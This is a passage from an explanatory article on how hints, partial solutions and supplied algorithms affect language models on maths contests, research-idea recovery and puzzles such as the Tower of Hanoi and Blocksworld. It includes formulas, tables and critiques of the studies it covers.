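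The benefit of a hint also depends on how much work the solver may do after reading it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, models received part of another model's reasoning on AIME problems. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy stayed low until they were given most of the reasoning. They often did better when they could continue the partial reasoning themselves.

### Hints graded by kind

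An outline covers every part of the argument, as a masked solution does and an opening doesn't, but somebody has chosen what to keep. The outline in the table above is much shorter than half the solution and points directly to the key constant. It would probably help more than random words of the same length, though van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test this.

The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) tests hints on Keye-VL 1.5, an eight-billion-parameter model for text, pictures and video from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Its developers graded the hints by how concrete they are. The model made four attempts at each of about 8,000 problems with every level of hint. The problems came from its training data, which ranges from mathematics to charts and puzzles.

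| Hint | Problems with no correct attempt | Average correct attempts out of four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.56% | 1.62 |
| 1. Core concept, or what to notice in the picture | 13.44% | 2.53 |
| 2. General strategy | 12.25% | 2.66 |
| 3. Theorem, formula or tool | 10.08% | 2.70 |
| 4. First concrete step | 8.96% | 2.87 |
| 5. Complete solution | 0.20% | 3.96 |

The vaguest hint removed almost half of the complete failures. Moving from that hint to the first concrete step removed less than another fifth of the original failures. The truncation curve shows the opposite pattern, with the first bit of help having the least effect. A solution often opens with notation and definitions, while even a vague remark about the right concept can change the approach.

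The developers ran equal numbers of hinted and unhinted attempts on the same problems, so the selection effect that makes worthless hints look useful doesn't arise. Some of the gain may still come from reading the picture better rather than reasoning better, since a level-1 hint can point out a feature of the picture. The hint in the last row reveals the answer, so that result shows only that the model can nearly always use a finished solution.

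### Trading help for size

Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one formula to the scores of each model family at all levels of help:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | Scale of the model: the base-10 logarithm of its training compute or of its number of parameters, so adding 1 means ten times as much |
| H | Amount of help |
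| β₁, β₂ | How strongly scale and help push accuracy up |
| β₃ | A constant that shifts the curve and reflects how hard the test is for that family |
| σ | A function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve |
| L, A | Lower and upper ends of the curve; A can be below 1 if even full help leaves errors |
| F | Floor: the score a model gets when the curve lies below it |

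As an example with invented values, let F = 0.02, L = 0, A = 0.9, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −46. A model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs has C = 20. From scratch (H = 0), the sum inside σ is −6 and the curve gives 0.2%, which is below the floor, so the model scores 2%. At H = 0.5 the sum is −3 and accuracy is 4.3%. At H = 1 the sum is 0 and accuracy is 45%. A model with C = 23 reaches the same sum without a hint, so in this example a full hint raises accuracy as much as a thousand times more training compute would.

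Help of size H raises accuracy as much as adding (β₂/β₁) × H units of C. Under the formula, this ratio is the same at every accuracy above the floor, so the combinations of scale and help that give equal accuracy form parallel straight lines on a graph of scale against help. The measured combinations came fairly close to that.

Revealing part of a solution can substitute for a large amount of training compute. From scratch, Delphi models stayed near zero on GSM8K until their training compute reached 10²² FLOPs. With half of the solution's words visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about a thousandth of that compute, scored above 7%. However, copied answers may account for part of this. Among the smallest models, size made little difference to accuracy on masked solutions, as one would expect if the models were often just copying a visible answer.

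The formula approximates the measured accuracy, with an average error across the families of 3.1 percentage points for masking and 3.3 for truncation, compared with 1.8 and 1.6 for curves fitted separately to each model and hint level. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean equal ability, since a small model that completes a partly written solution may score the same as a large model that finds the solution alone.

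### Forecasts from models that score zero

To make a forecast, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to the scores of a family's smallest models at every level of help. They then set H to zero and C to the size of a larger model. Across GSM8K, the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the median error was 4.3 percentage points. An ordinary S-curve fitted only to the same models' scores without help had a median error of 21 points.

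The gap was widest where the small models' results were least informative. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the ordinary curve predicted an AIME score near 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. It averaged separate predictions from masking and truncation, and some of its accuracy comes from errors that cancel. On Delphi, masking alone underpredicted and truncation alone overpredicted when the target had more than ten times the compute of the models used for the fit.

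Giving models the full answer some of the time would not have distinguished between those that solve nothing alone. A model that solves a share a of the problems from scratch and receives the answer with probability H scores H + (1 − H)a, so every model with a = 0 would score 50% at H = 0.5. Partial solutions are informative because models that solve nothing alone differ in how well they can complete them. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed in this way on the olympiad programming problems that both had failed.

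This skill correlates with the ability to solve problems alone. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven weak models that solved AIME problems from scratch in 0.06% to 0.81% of attempts, and established their true ranking with 4,096 attempts per problem. When the models were shown a truncated solution, one attempt per problem recovered that ranking about as well as five attempts without a hint. When they were shown a solution with parts masked, one attempt did no better on the AIME than one without a hint, because some model families gained more from masked text than others. A model's score with a hint therefore also depends on how well it handles that form of hint.

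### When a whole solution is not enough

Delphi models trained with less than 10²² FLOPs got at most 12% of GSM8K problems right under truncation, even at H = 1, where they had the entire worked solution except the answer. The solution did help, since they scored between 0.5% and 2% from scratch.

These failures can't be explained by a missing idea. In the AIME example, a model would have to read that b is 21 or 49 and that the two must be added, and still not answer 70. The models may have made arithmetic mistakes, or may not have treated the text as a solution to be finished. Answers also counted as wrong if they didn't follow a particular marker. The accuracy figure alone can't separate these causes. Whatever the causes, an outline would presumably help such models even less, since it leaves them more of the work.

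Models with further training use a solution better, though not always perfectly. In *Off-Context GRPO*, a paper on using hints during training, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen2.5 model progressively longer openings of solutions to hard contest problems. Its success rate rose from 9.1% with no help to 79.0% with the full solution. About a fifth of attempts therefore failed even though the full solutions included the answer. Keye-VL 1.5 got 99% of attempts right when it had a complete solution.

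### More help on a single problem

Extra help has a much less regular effect on individual problems than the smooth curves suggest. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) took the long reasoning that Qwen3-4B-Thinking produces before it answers and split it into episodes wherever the model paused to reconsider, at words such as "wait" or "hmm". They gave a growing number of these episodes, starting from the first, to the sibling model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which reasons much more briefly. They recorded K\*, the smallest number of episodes with which the instruct model reached the right answer.

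The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament. Between 36% and 50% needed no hint. When a partial hint worked, the instruct model needed on average 27.5% of the episodes and 11.9% of the text. But success, once reached, continued at every later level on only 25% to 32% of problems. On the rest, the model could succeed with some number of episodes and fail with more. Fan and colleagues conclude that a few pivotal episodes matter far more than the amount of reasoning shown, and that extra episodes can distract the solver.

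Luck could produce some of this pattern, because the published algorithm makes only one attempt at each level. A model that is right 90% of the time at each of ten further levels would succeed at all ten only 35% of the time, even if the extra text never did any harm. K\* has a similar problem because it records the first success in a series of attempts, so a lucky attempt can look like a hint that worked.

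Studies that estimate the chance of success at each point in a model's reasoning avoid part of this difficulty. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) tracks that chance through models' own reasoning on AIME 2024 problems. The chance sometimes fell, but it often jumped within a short passage, which suggests that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports more gradual progress for a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1. Its chance of success usually rose through several intermediate gains rather than one jump, with some dips.

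The average success rate can rise smoothly even when progress on each problem is uneven. For example, ten problems might each have one pivotal step, which comes a tenth of the way through the solution in the first problem, two tenths in the second, and so on. If the solver always fails before it sees the pivotal step and always succeeds afterwards, its success rate on each problem jumps suddenly, but the average over the ten climbs evenly from 0 to 100%. The average would still climb with a few dips on individual problems, as long as more problems gained than lost each time more of the solution was revealed.

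The design of *Hinted Scaling Laws* smooths the curves further. For the AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, each problem has ten reference solutions, which may reach the key step at different points, and masking hides different words each time. Those solutions are also finished write-ups, whereas Fan and colleagues' hints are raw reasoning, cut at the points where the model began to doubt itself, so revealing one more episode may add a mistaken step.

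The average curve therefore can't be used to decide how much of a particular solution to reveal. In the AIME example, most of the gain from revealing more of the solution from the start would probably come between 40% and 50%, where the number 56 appears. A one-line hint to look for that constant might help as much.

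## The size of a hint in bits: recovering ideas from recent papers

The share of a solution that a hint reveals is only a rough measure of the hint's value. Another measure is how unlikely the solver was to think of the hint's content without help. If the solver would have found it with probability p, the hint is worth −log₂ p bits. A fact that the solver would guess half the time is worth one bit, and a fact it would guess once in 1,024 tries is worth ten.

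For hard problems, p is usually too small to measure by sampling. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) instead have the solver state its probabilities before it receives any help. They used this method to test how close current models come to the ideas in AI papers probably too recent to be in their training data.

### Questions with priced answers

The solver sees no part of the target idea. It asks a multiple-choice question about the idea and gives each answer a probability. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the target and picks one of the answers, which counts as −log₂ of the probability the solver gave it, in bits. The solver keeps reasoning and asking questions until it submits an idea, and a third model judges whether that idea matches the target. The total, K, is the sum of the bits for each answer plus −log₂ of the judge's pass rate, which accounts for ideas the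 judge accepts only some of the time. The guide can't add an answer or an explanation, so K includes all of its help.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with simplified probabilities for ResNet, an image-recognition network. The solver's first question is about the field, and it assigns 45% to language processing, 25% to robotics and 30% to computer vision. The guide picks computer vision, which adds −log₂ 0.30, or 1.74 bits. The next two answers, which the solver had given a joint probability of 2%, add 5.64 bits. The solver then proposes that layers should learn corrections to their input, with shortcuts that carry the input forward unchanged. The judge accepts this proposal, so the hints total 7.38 bits.

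Without a guide, the solver could sample answers from its own probabilities. It would give the same three answers with probability 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, or 2^(−7.38). If the rest of its reasoning went the same way, it would reach the idea in at least about 1 in 167 attempts.

### Why the cost guarantees a minimum chance

The theorem extends this to any set of questions. An unguided run is the same procedure, except that the solver draws every answer from its own stated probabilities. With E for the average over guided runs:

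chance that an unguided run succeeds ≥ E[2^(−K)] ≥ 2^(−E[K])

The proof has five steps:

1. Fix all of the solver's random choices except the answers, as if it had rolled its dice in advance. Its questions and probabilities now depend only on the answers so far.
2. Take a guided run whose answers had probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. An unguided run draws the same answers with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.
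3. When it does, the solver reasons as before and submits the same idea, which the judge accepts at the same rate. Multiplying the answer probabilities by this pass rate gives 2^(−K), by the definition of K.
4. Other answers may also lead to success, but they can only raise the chance. It is therefore at least 2^(−K).
5. This holds for every roll of the dice and every choice by the guide, so it also holds on average.

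The second inequality gives a simpler but weaker bound. If half of the guided runs use 10 bits and half use 30, E[2^(−K)] is about 1 in 2,000, whereas the average of 20 bits gives only 1 in a million. The proof assumes only that the guide picks from the answers it is offered, so it holds even if the guide has complete information about the target.

### Small hints, large hints and a one-way bound

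If a successful guided run uses 10 bits of hints, the unguided solver needs at most about 1,000 attempts on average. When a program or proof checker can test each attempt with little compute, a hint of that size only saves sampling. With 70 bits, the unguided solver is only guaranteed to succeed about once in 10²¹ attempts on average, which is far more than anyone could run. A hint of that size may supply something the solver would practically never find on its own.

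A low K proves that the solver's unguided chance of success is reasonably high, but a high K doesn't prove that it is low, because the bound is only a minimum. Suppose a solver asks ten yes-or-no questions about details that don't matter, and gives each answer a 50% probability. It would succeed whatever the answers were, but K would be 10 bits, and the bound would guarantee only a 1 in 1,024 chance. In real runs, different questions and wordings can lead to the same idea, but K counts only the path that the guide took. The guide may also take a path that uses more bits than necessary, or the solver may state poor probabilities.

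The number of bits needed also depends on the design of the questions. On 40 papers that Wen and colleagues used to develop the method, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 63.7 bits when it submitted one idea at a time and 53.1 when it could submit eight with probabilities attached. The change raised the guaranteed chance about 1,500-fold.

A model might also have good research ideas of its own and still need a hint of many bits to recover the idea of a particular paper, because it is very unlikely to produce that exact idea. Similarly, language models routinely write good paragraphs, although any given paragraph might take hundreds of bits to specify.

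### Bits of human help in safety tests

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already measured help in bits in 2024, when they tested AI agents for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to spread copies of themselves. They split tasks into milestones and gave the agent ten tries at each one, setting up the work beforehand as if it had already reached the earlier milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reports that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all forty runs on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". When no runs succeeded, their method was to have a human expert help the agent and to measure how much help it needed.

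*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains and tests this measure. At each step, the model produces several possible actions, and the expert goes through them from most to least probable and takes the first that seems to make progress. Choosing the i-th action counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the first action counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the tenth as 6.8. Adding up the bits and converting the total to a probability gives an estimate of how often the agent would succeed alone.

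The problem is that each step counts as at least 1 bit, even when every action on the list would work. An agent that completes twenty trivial steps would get an estimated success rate of about one in a million, although it would almost always succeed. On ten tasks, Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were consistently lower than the measured success rates and correlated little with them.

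In Wen and colleagues' method, an answer takes almost no bits if the solver gives it a probability near 1. Their result is also only a lower bound, which limits its use in safety tests, where evaluators need to know how high the chance of a dangerous success could be.

### What counts as the same idea

The main test used 87 papers that topped Hugging Face's daily list of AI papers between May and early September 2026. To exclude papers that the models already knew, Wen and colleagues asked each model to describe what a paper had done, given its title, and dropped the paper if any model's description scored 80 or more out of 100. The published scores are for Claude Fable 5, although the main test used the later Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5 summarised each paper's idea, Fable 5 served as the guide and GPT-5.5 as the judge.

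The judge applies two standards. Under the looser one, Directional, an idea must address the same specific problem, make the same type of contribution and be about as sensible as the original, but it can use a different mechanism. Restating the older method that the paper improves on isn't enough. Under the stricter standard, Essence, the idea must also include the paper's central object and, at least roughly, its defining mechanism. Names, datasets, model sizes and exact formulas don't matter under either standard. The judge normally gives three verdicts on an Essence submission. One acceptance is enough, but getting only one out of three adds 1.58 bits.

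One of the development papers presents SkillNet, a shared collection of reusable skills for AI agents. It creates skills automatically from sources such as GitHub code repositories, grades them on five qualities and links them in a network of relations. With Fable 5 as the solver, a successful run went as follows:

| Bits so far | What the solver's idea contained |
|---|---|
| 11.9 | The field: memory, retrieval and knowledge for language agents |
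| 32.8 | A library of reusable skills |
| 48.2 | A shared hub in which a language model checks the contributed skills (passes Directional) |
| 62.0 | A "skill ontology", a scheme that organises the skills and their relations |
| 64.1 | The finished idea (passes Essence) |

The accepted idea did not include the name SkillNet or the creation of skills from GitHub repositories, so it is closer to an outline of the system than a full description.

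### The results for 87 papers

Under the Essence standard, Fable 5.1 had the lowest median of any single model, at 69.9 bits, compared with 70.4 for Opus 5 and 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra. GLM 5.3, whose weights are public, needed 102.4. The medians count each failure as requiring infinitely many bits. These four models and GPT-5.6 Sol together recovered the essence in 354 of 435 runs within the spending limits. Under the Directional standard, Opus 5 had the lowest median, at 47.4 bits.

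Help totaling 69.9 bits guarantees a chance of only about 1 in 10²¹. Even the Essence success that needed the fewest bits, by GPT-6 Astra on a robotics paper, took 30.7 bits, which guarantees a chance of only 1 in 1.7 billion. So the bound doesn't show, for any of these papers, that a realistic amount of sampling could have replaced the guide's help.

Seventy bits is still very little text, about the information in fifteen random letters, so a hint of a few words can be far too large to replace by guessing. A written outline contains many more bits, but most of them concern wording and minor details. Reproducing the summaries word for word would have taken GLM 5.3 a median of 1,147 bits, more than ten times as many as recovering their essence.

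An ensemble that picks Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra at random before each attempt needed a median of 55.8 bits, which raised the guaranteed chance about 18,000-fold over Fable 5.1 alone. On any given paper, the ensemble needs at most 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) more than the best of the three models, and which model is best varies a great deal between papers. For example, a paper about image-generating networks with 1,000 layers needed 96.4 bits with Fable 5.1, 55.9 with GPT-6 Astra, 40.1 with Opus 5 and 41.7 with the ensemble.

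Some of the ensemble's advantage comes from luck in individual runs. Wen and colleagues ran Opus 5 twice on the development papers under the Directional standard. The medians were similar, at 45.0 and 46.4 bits, but the bit counts for individual papers were only moderately correlated between runs. Combining the two runs lowered the median to 41.6 bits, even though both used the same model. Since the theorem concerns an average over guided runs, one run gives only a rough figure for a single paper.

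### Where the bits went

Opus 5 recovered the essence of 74 test papers, using an average of 72.2 bits of hints per paper. Of these, 11.6 bits were used to locate the field, 3.5 to name the type of contribution, and 43.7, the largest part, to find keywords. In a keyword question, the solver names kinds of concept that might be missing, the guide picks one, and the solver lists 64 phrases of that kind. If none fits, the guide can reveal the first two letters of the right phrase. Opus 5 needed letters for a fifth of its keywords, and those keywords accounted for 45% of the bits used on keywords.

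Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding concepts that weren't among the model's first guesses. The method may also have added to the number of bits, because revealing letters spells out one exact phrase when a synonym might have worked equally well.

Bits add up, so a paper that combines many separate ideas should take more bits to recover than a paper with one. No model met even the Directional standard for the report on Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, and Wen and colleagues attribute this to its many new techniques. Longer papers didn't need significantly more bits, and neither did longer summaries.

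GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share the same pretrained model, but further training reduced the median Directional cost on the development papers from 100.6 bits to 53.4. GLM 5.3 may have become better at finding ideas, asking useful questions or judging its own guesses, but the total number of bits doesn't show which.

### Free help and a model as judge

Only the choice between answers counts toward the hint's size. A list of possible answers adds no bits if it is the same for every paper. For the opening questions, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a tree of 3,035 research topics and a list of 11 types of contribution. The theorem allows both to go uncounted because an unguided solver would have them too. But a tree that already contains the right branch still helps the solver, and so does the fixed procedure of settling the field, then the type of contribution, then the missing concepts. The chance of success that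 the theorem guarantees therefore applies to a model that has the tree, the list and the procedure. A model that is simply asked for a research idea might do worse.

The fixed tree can also make an idea look harder to find than it is. It gives all the options at each branch equal probability, so a solver can't save bits by treating popular topics as more likely.

The solver also learns when its idea has met the Directional standard. Wen and colleagues count this message, usually about 2 bits, toward the total, but strictly speaking their Essence bound applies to a slightly altered version of the procedure.

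The results also depend heavily on what the judge accepts. On the same 74 papers, moving from the Directional to the Essence standard raised the average number of bits Opus 5 needed by 15.4, equivalent to a 43,000-fold drop in the guaranteed chance of success. GPT-5.5 judged whether ideas met each standard, using summaries written by another model. A vague idea might pass because it fits many papers. Wen and colleagues saw some vague wording but no attempts to exploit the judge in more serious ways.

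### Having the idea and making it work

In this test, a guide confirms the solver's correct guesses. A researcher without a guide would have to work out which of a huge number of ideas was worth pursuing, and Wen and colleagues note that their test doesn't measure whether a model can do that.

A model that recovers an idea must still carry it out. *NatureBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can match the published results of papers in Nature and its sister journals. In an analysis of 900 runs, agents matched the original paper's result only 37.7% of the time when they used the same broad family of methods, and 29.6% of the time when they used a different one. But the agents chose their own methods, and a family of methods is much vaguer than an outline, so a more specific plan might have helped them more.

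## Puzzles and research code where a correct plan was not enough

In contest programming, models sometimes failed to implement a solution even with a correct editorial, but an editorial leaves many details open. Two experiments from 2025 supplied more explicit plans. In one, models scored no better on a puzzle when they were given a complete algorithm for it. In the other, AI agents received pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for a known improvement to a training script, and even the best of them recovered less than half of the gain.

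### Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of n disks on one of them, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. The well-known solution is to move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target, and then move the other n − 1 on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023.

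Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking* to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers collected 25 attempts at each number of disks. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. The models solved small puzzles reliably, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero.

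The researchers then added the algorithm to the prompt as pseudocode. In words, it runs as follows:

1. If there is only one disk to move, move it from the source peg to the target.
2. Otherwise, use this same procedure to move all but the largest disk from the source to the spare peg.
3. Move the largest disk from the source to the target.
4. Use the procedure again to move the other disks from the spare peg to the target.

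With pegs A, B and C and disks numbered from the smallest, the moves for three disks are 1→C, 2→B, 1→B, 3→C, 1→A, 2→C, 1→C. For a taller stack, the procedure calls itself many levels deep, and the model has to track every level and every disk's position.

Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same number of disks. This surprised Shojaee and colleagues, because finding a solution should take far more computation than following one. They concluded that reasoning models have a limited ability to follow logical steps.

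However, the models probably knew the algorithm already. Shojaee and colleagues think it likely that the training data includes standard solutions to their puzzles. If a model would have used the same procedure anyway, the hint gives it almost no new information, so there is no reason to expect a gain.

To test this explanation, they repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. A line holds n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and one empty space between them. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left. A checker can slide into the empty space or jump into it over one checker of the other colour. Swapping the two sides takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 24 for four checkers of each colour. The models failed at about that size, and the supplied algorithm again made no real difference.

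But this algorithm is hardly a plan, because it only tells the model to try the legal moves one after another and back up from dead ends. The model still has to search, and dead ends come early. From RR_BB, for example, sliding both red checkers forward gives _RRBB, where nothing can move.

A proper plan for Checker Jumping would be short. With four checkers of each colour, red makes one move, blue two, red three, blue four, red four, blue four, red three, blue two and red one. Neither colour ever has more than one legal move, so these nine numbers determine the whole solution. Shojaee and colleagues didn't give the models this plan, so their result on this puzzle doesn't show whether the models could have followed it.

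### Output limits and programs

Critics objected that the models failed because they ran out of space for their answers, not because they lacked the ability to solve the puzzles. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points to answers in which a model gave the start of the solution, wrote that the pattern continues, and stopped to keep the answer short.

The objection holds for the largest puzzles. Each move takes roughly ten tokens, and the prompt required the model to list every move in both its reasoning and its answer. Twelve disks therefore need about 80,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. But eight disks need only about 5,000, so the limit can't explain why accuracy had already collapsed there. With eight disks, the first wrong move also typically came early, around move 40 or 50 out of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*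 (2025) reran the experiment with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached that limit, which again suggests that length wasn't the main problem.

Models may also stop reasoning early. Shojaee and colleagues found that as puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that models use fewer tokens on a task when success looks unlikely.

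*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also reports a test that accepted a program instead of a list of moves. Models succeeded in writing a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks, which is 32,767 moves long. Shojaee and colleagues respond to such proposals that programs for these puzzles are standard, so writing one is weak evidence of a model's own reasoning. But a correct program contains the whole plan and leaves only the execution to a computer, so a model that can write one isn't missing the plan.

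### Small errors over long chains

Sinha and colleagues read the Apple results this way too. The models followed the correct plan for many moves before their first mistake, so the failures were in execution. With the same accuracy on every move, the simple chain model predicts a steep fall as disks are added:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
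| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

A sudden collapse therefore doesn't mean that a model stops reasoning at a certain size, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves it must get right. DeepSeek R1, for example, solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it would solve only 3% with nine disks, close to the complete failure Shojaee and colleagues observed.

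The same arithmetic gives the longest chain, H steps, that a model can complete with a chosen probability s when each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% chance of success, the chain length H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Reducing the error rate tenfold allows chains about ten times as long, even though the gain from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show on a test of single steps.

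Sinha and colleagues measured this length directly with their adding task. Models received a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many five-letter words, followed by a list of words whose numbers they had to add. The list is the plan, so the model only has to look up numbers and add them. The longest lists that models could handle in one answer with at least 80% accuracy were:

| Model | Steps |
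|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete more than six steps. The task is easier than the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, whereas each disk move depends on all the earlier ones.

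### Why accuracy falls so suddenly

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave models an even simpler rule for the Tower of Hanoi, one that needs no recursion. The model writes the move number in binary and uses the position of the last 1 to find which disk to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The researchers also labelled the disks in random order to prevent models from reciting a memorised solution. They asked for the first c moves of the ten-disk puzzle, and the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 still collapsed as c grew.

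They report that a constant error rate per token fits such results badly. In their model, small inaccuracies build up in attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant earlier parts of a text. The model writes a wrong token once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of ways in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

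accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this formula, using an invented value of 0.0001 for r, to a constant error rate that gives the same accuracy at 100 moves.

| Moves | Accumulating errors | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays high for longer and then falls faster, which looks even more like a sudden loss of ability. This error model could also explain why DeepSeek R1 still collapsed when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its word choice, since these errors arise before a word is chosen. However, a good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, and the formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. It fitted once the prompt made Gemini follow one fixed procedure, which suggests that Gemini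 had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

Some instructions did make execution easier. For multiplication, Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial, such as 3x² + 5x + 2 for 352, which labels each digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash outscored the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given an ordinary prompt. The polynomial format made the right digits easier to find but didn't supply a missing mathematical idea.

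Long sequences of moves don't explain every failure on Apple's puzzles. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. Critics pointed out a mistake in the larger versions, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and typically made its first mistake by move 4. It solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The model may well have lacked a plan for River Crossing, but Shojaee and colleagues didn't test whether supplying one would help.

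### Newer models on the same puzzles

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles and dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that differed between puzzles. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

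They expected genuine step-by-step reasoning to get worse gradually, so they took the abrupt drops as a sign of shallow pattern matching. This inference doesn't work for the Tower of Hanoi, because a model that follows the right algorithm with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve the seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time and the twelve-disk puzzle only 2% of the time.

The models in this test date from 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are probably out of date. A better procedure can also remove the limit without a better model. Meyerson and colleagues showed this on the same puzzle by using voting to choose each move.

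### Blocksworld and the meaning of the rules

In *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks*, Goh, Kos and Goel (2026) found a very large gain without giving the model any plan. They tested OpenAI models on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle where a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. In one example, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The solution takes four actions: unstack yellow from orange, put yellow down, pick up orange, and stack it on red.

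The puzzles come in three versions with the same rules. Classic uses ordinary words, such as "unstack". Mystery replaces them with unrelated words, such as "feast", and Random replaces them with meaningless strings, such as "xptxjrdkbi3pqsqr". The ordinary prompt lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes. Goh and colleagues replaced it with a structured description of each action's goal, the method that achieves it, and the concepts involved, intending to convey why an action is useful as well as how it works. The description included one solved example but no plan for the puzzle at hand.

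The table gives the percentage of correct plans with the ordinary prompt and then with the structured one.

| Model | Classic | Mystery | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 → 45.3 | 0 → 5.5 | 0.8 → 4.8 |
| o1-mini | 56.7 → 57.0 | 19.1 → 16.8 | 9.3 → 27.0 |
| o1 | 95.7 → 98.5 | 74.3 → 83.3 | 31.5 → 97.3 |
| GPT-5 | 99.3 → 99.7 | 98.1 → 98.3 | 92.5 → 99.0 |

The largest gain was for o1, an early reasoning model, on the Random version. Goh and colleagues suggest that the code-like format led o1 to treat the strings like variables in a program. As evidence, they point out that Random went from being much harder for o1 than Mystery to being easier.

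A simpler explanation is that the structured prompt also translates the strings, defining one as the hand being empty and another as nothing being on top of an object. o1 could use this information to recognise the puzzle as Blocksworld, and it already solved 95.7% of the Classic version without help. The Mystery prompt contains similar explanations but keeps its misleading words, which may be why it helped less. Giving o1 the same translations in ordinary sentences would show how much the format itself contributes.

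The scoring may also account for part of the gain. Goh and colleagues changed the scoring of the Random version to accept answers with extra words. This would favour the structured prompt if the ordinary one was scored more strictly.

The prompts gave different kinds of help, which explains much of the contrast with the Tower of Hanoi. Apple's prompt gave models a plan they probably knew already, but they still had to write hundreds of moves. The Blocksworld prompt defined the symbols for o1, and a typical solution was short enough for it to complete. GPT-4o gained much less from the new prompt, but it also failed more than half of the Classic puzzles, where the words had their usual meanings.

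### Reproducing known improvements to a training script

In research programming, each step can be hard in itself. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on a public competition to train a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time on the same type of machine from 45 minutes to under three minutes. Their improvements ranged from a new training algorithm to better use of the hardware.

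The benchmark has 19 tasks. In each, an AI agent receives the script behind one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The score is the share of the human speed-up that it recovers:

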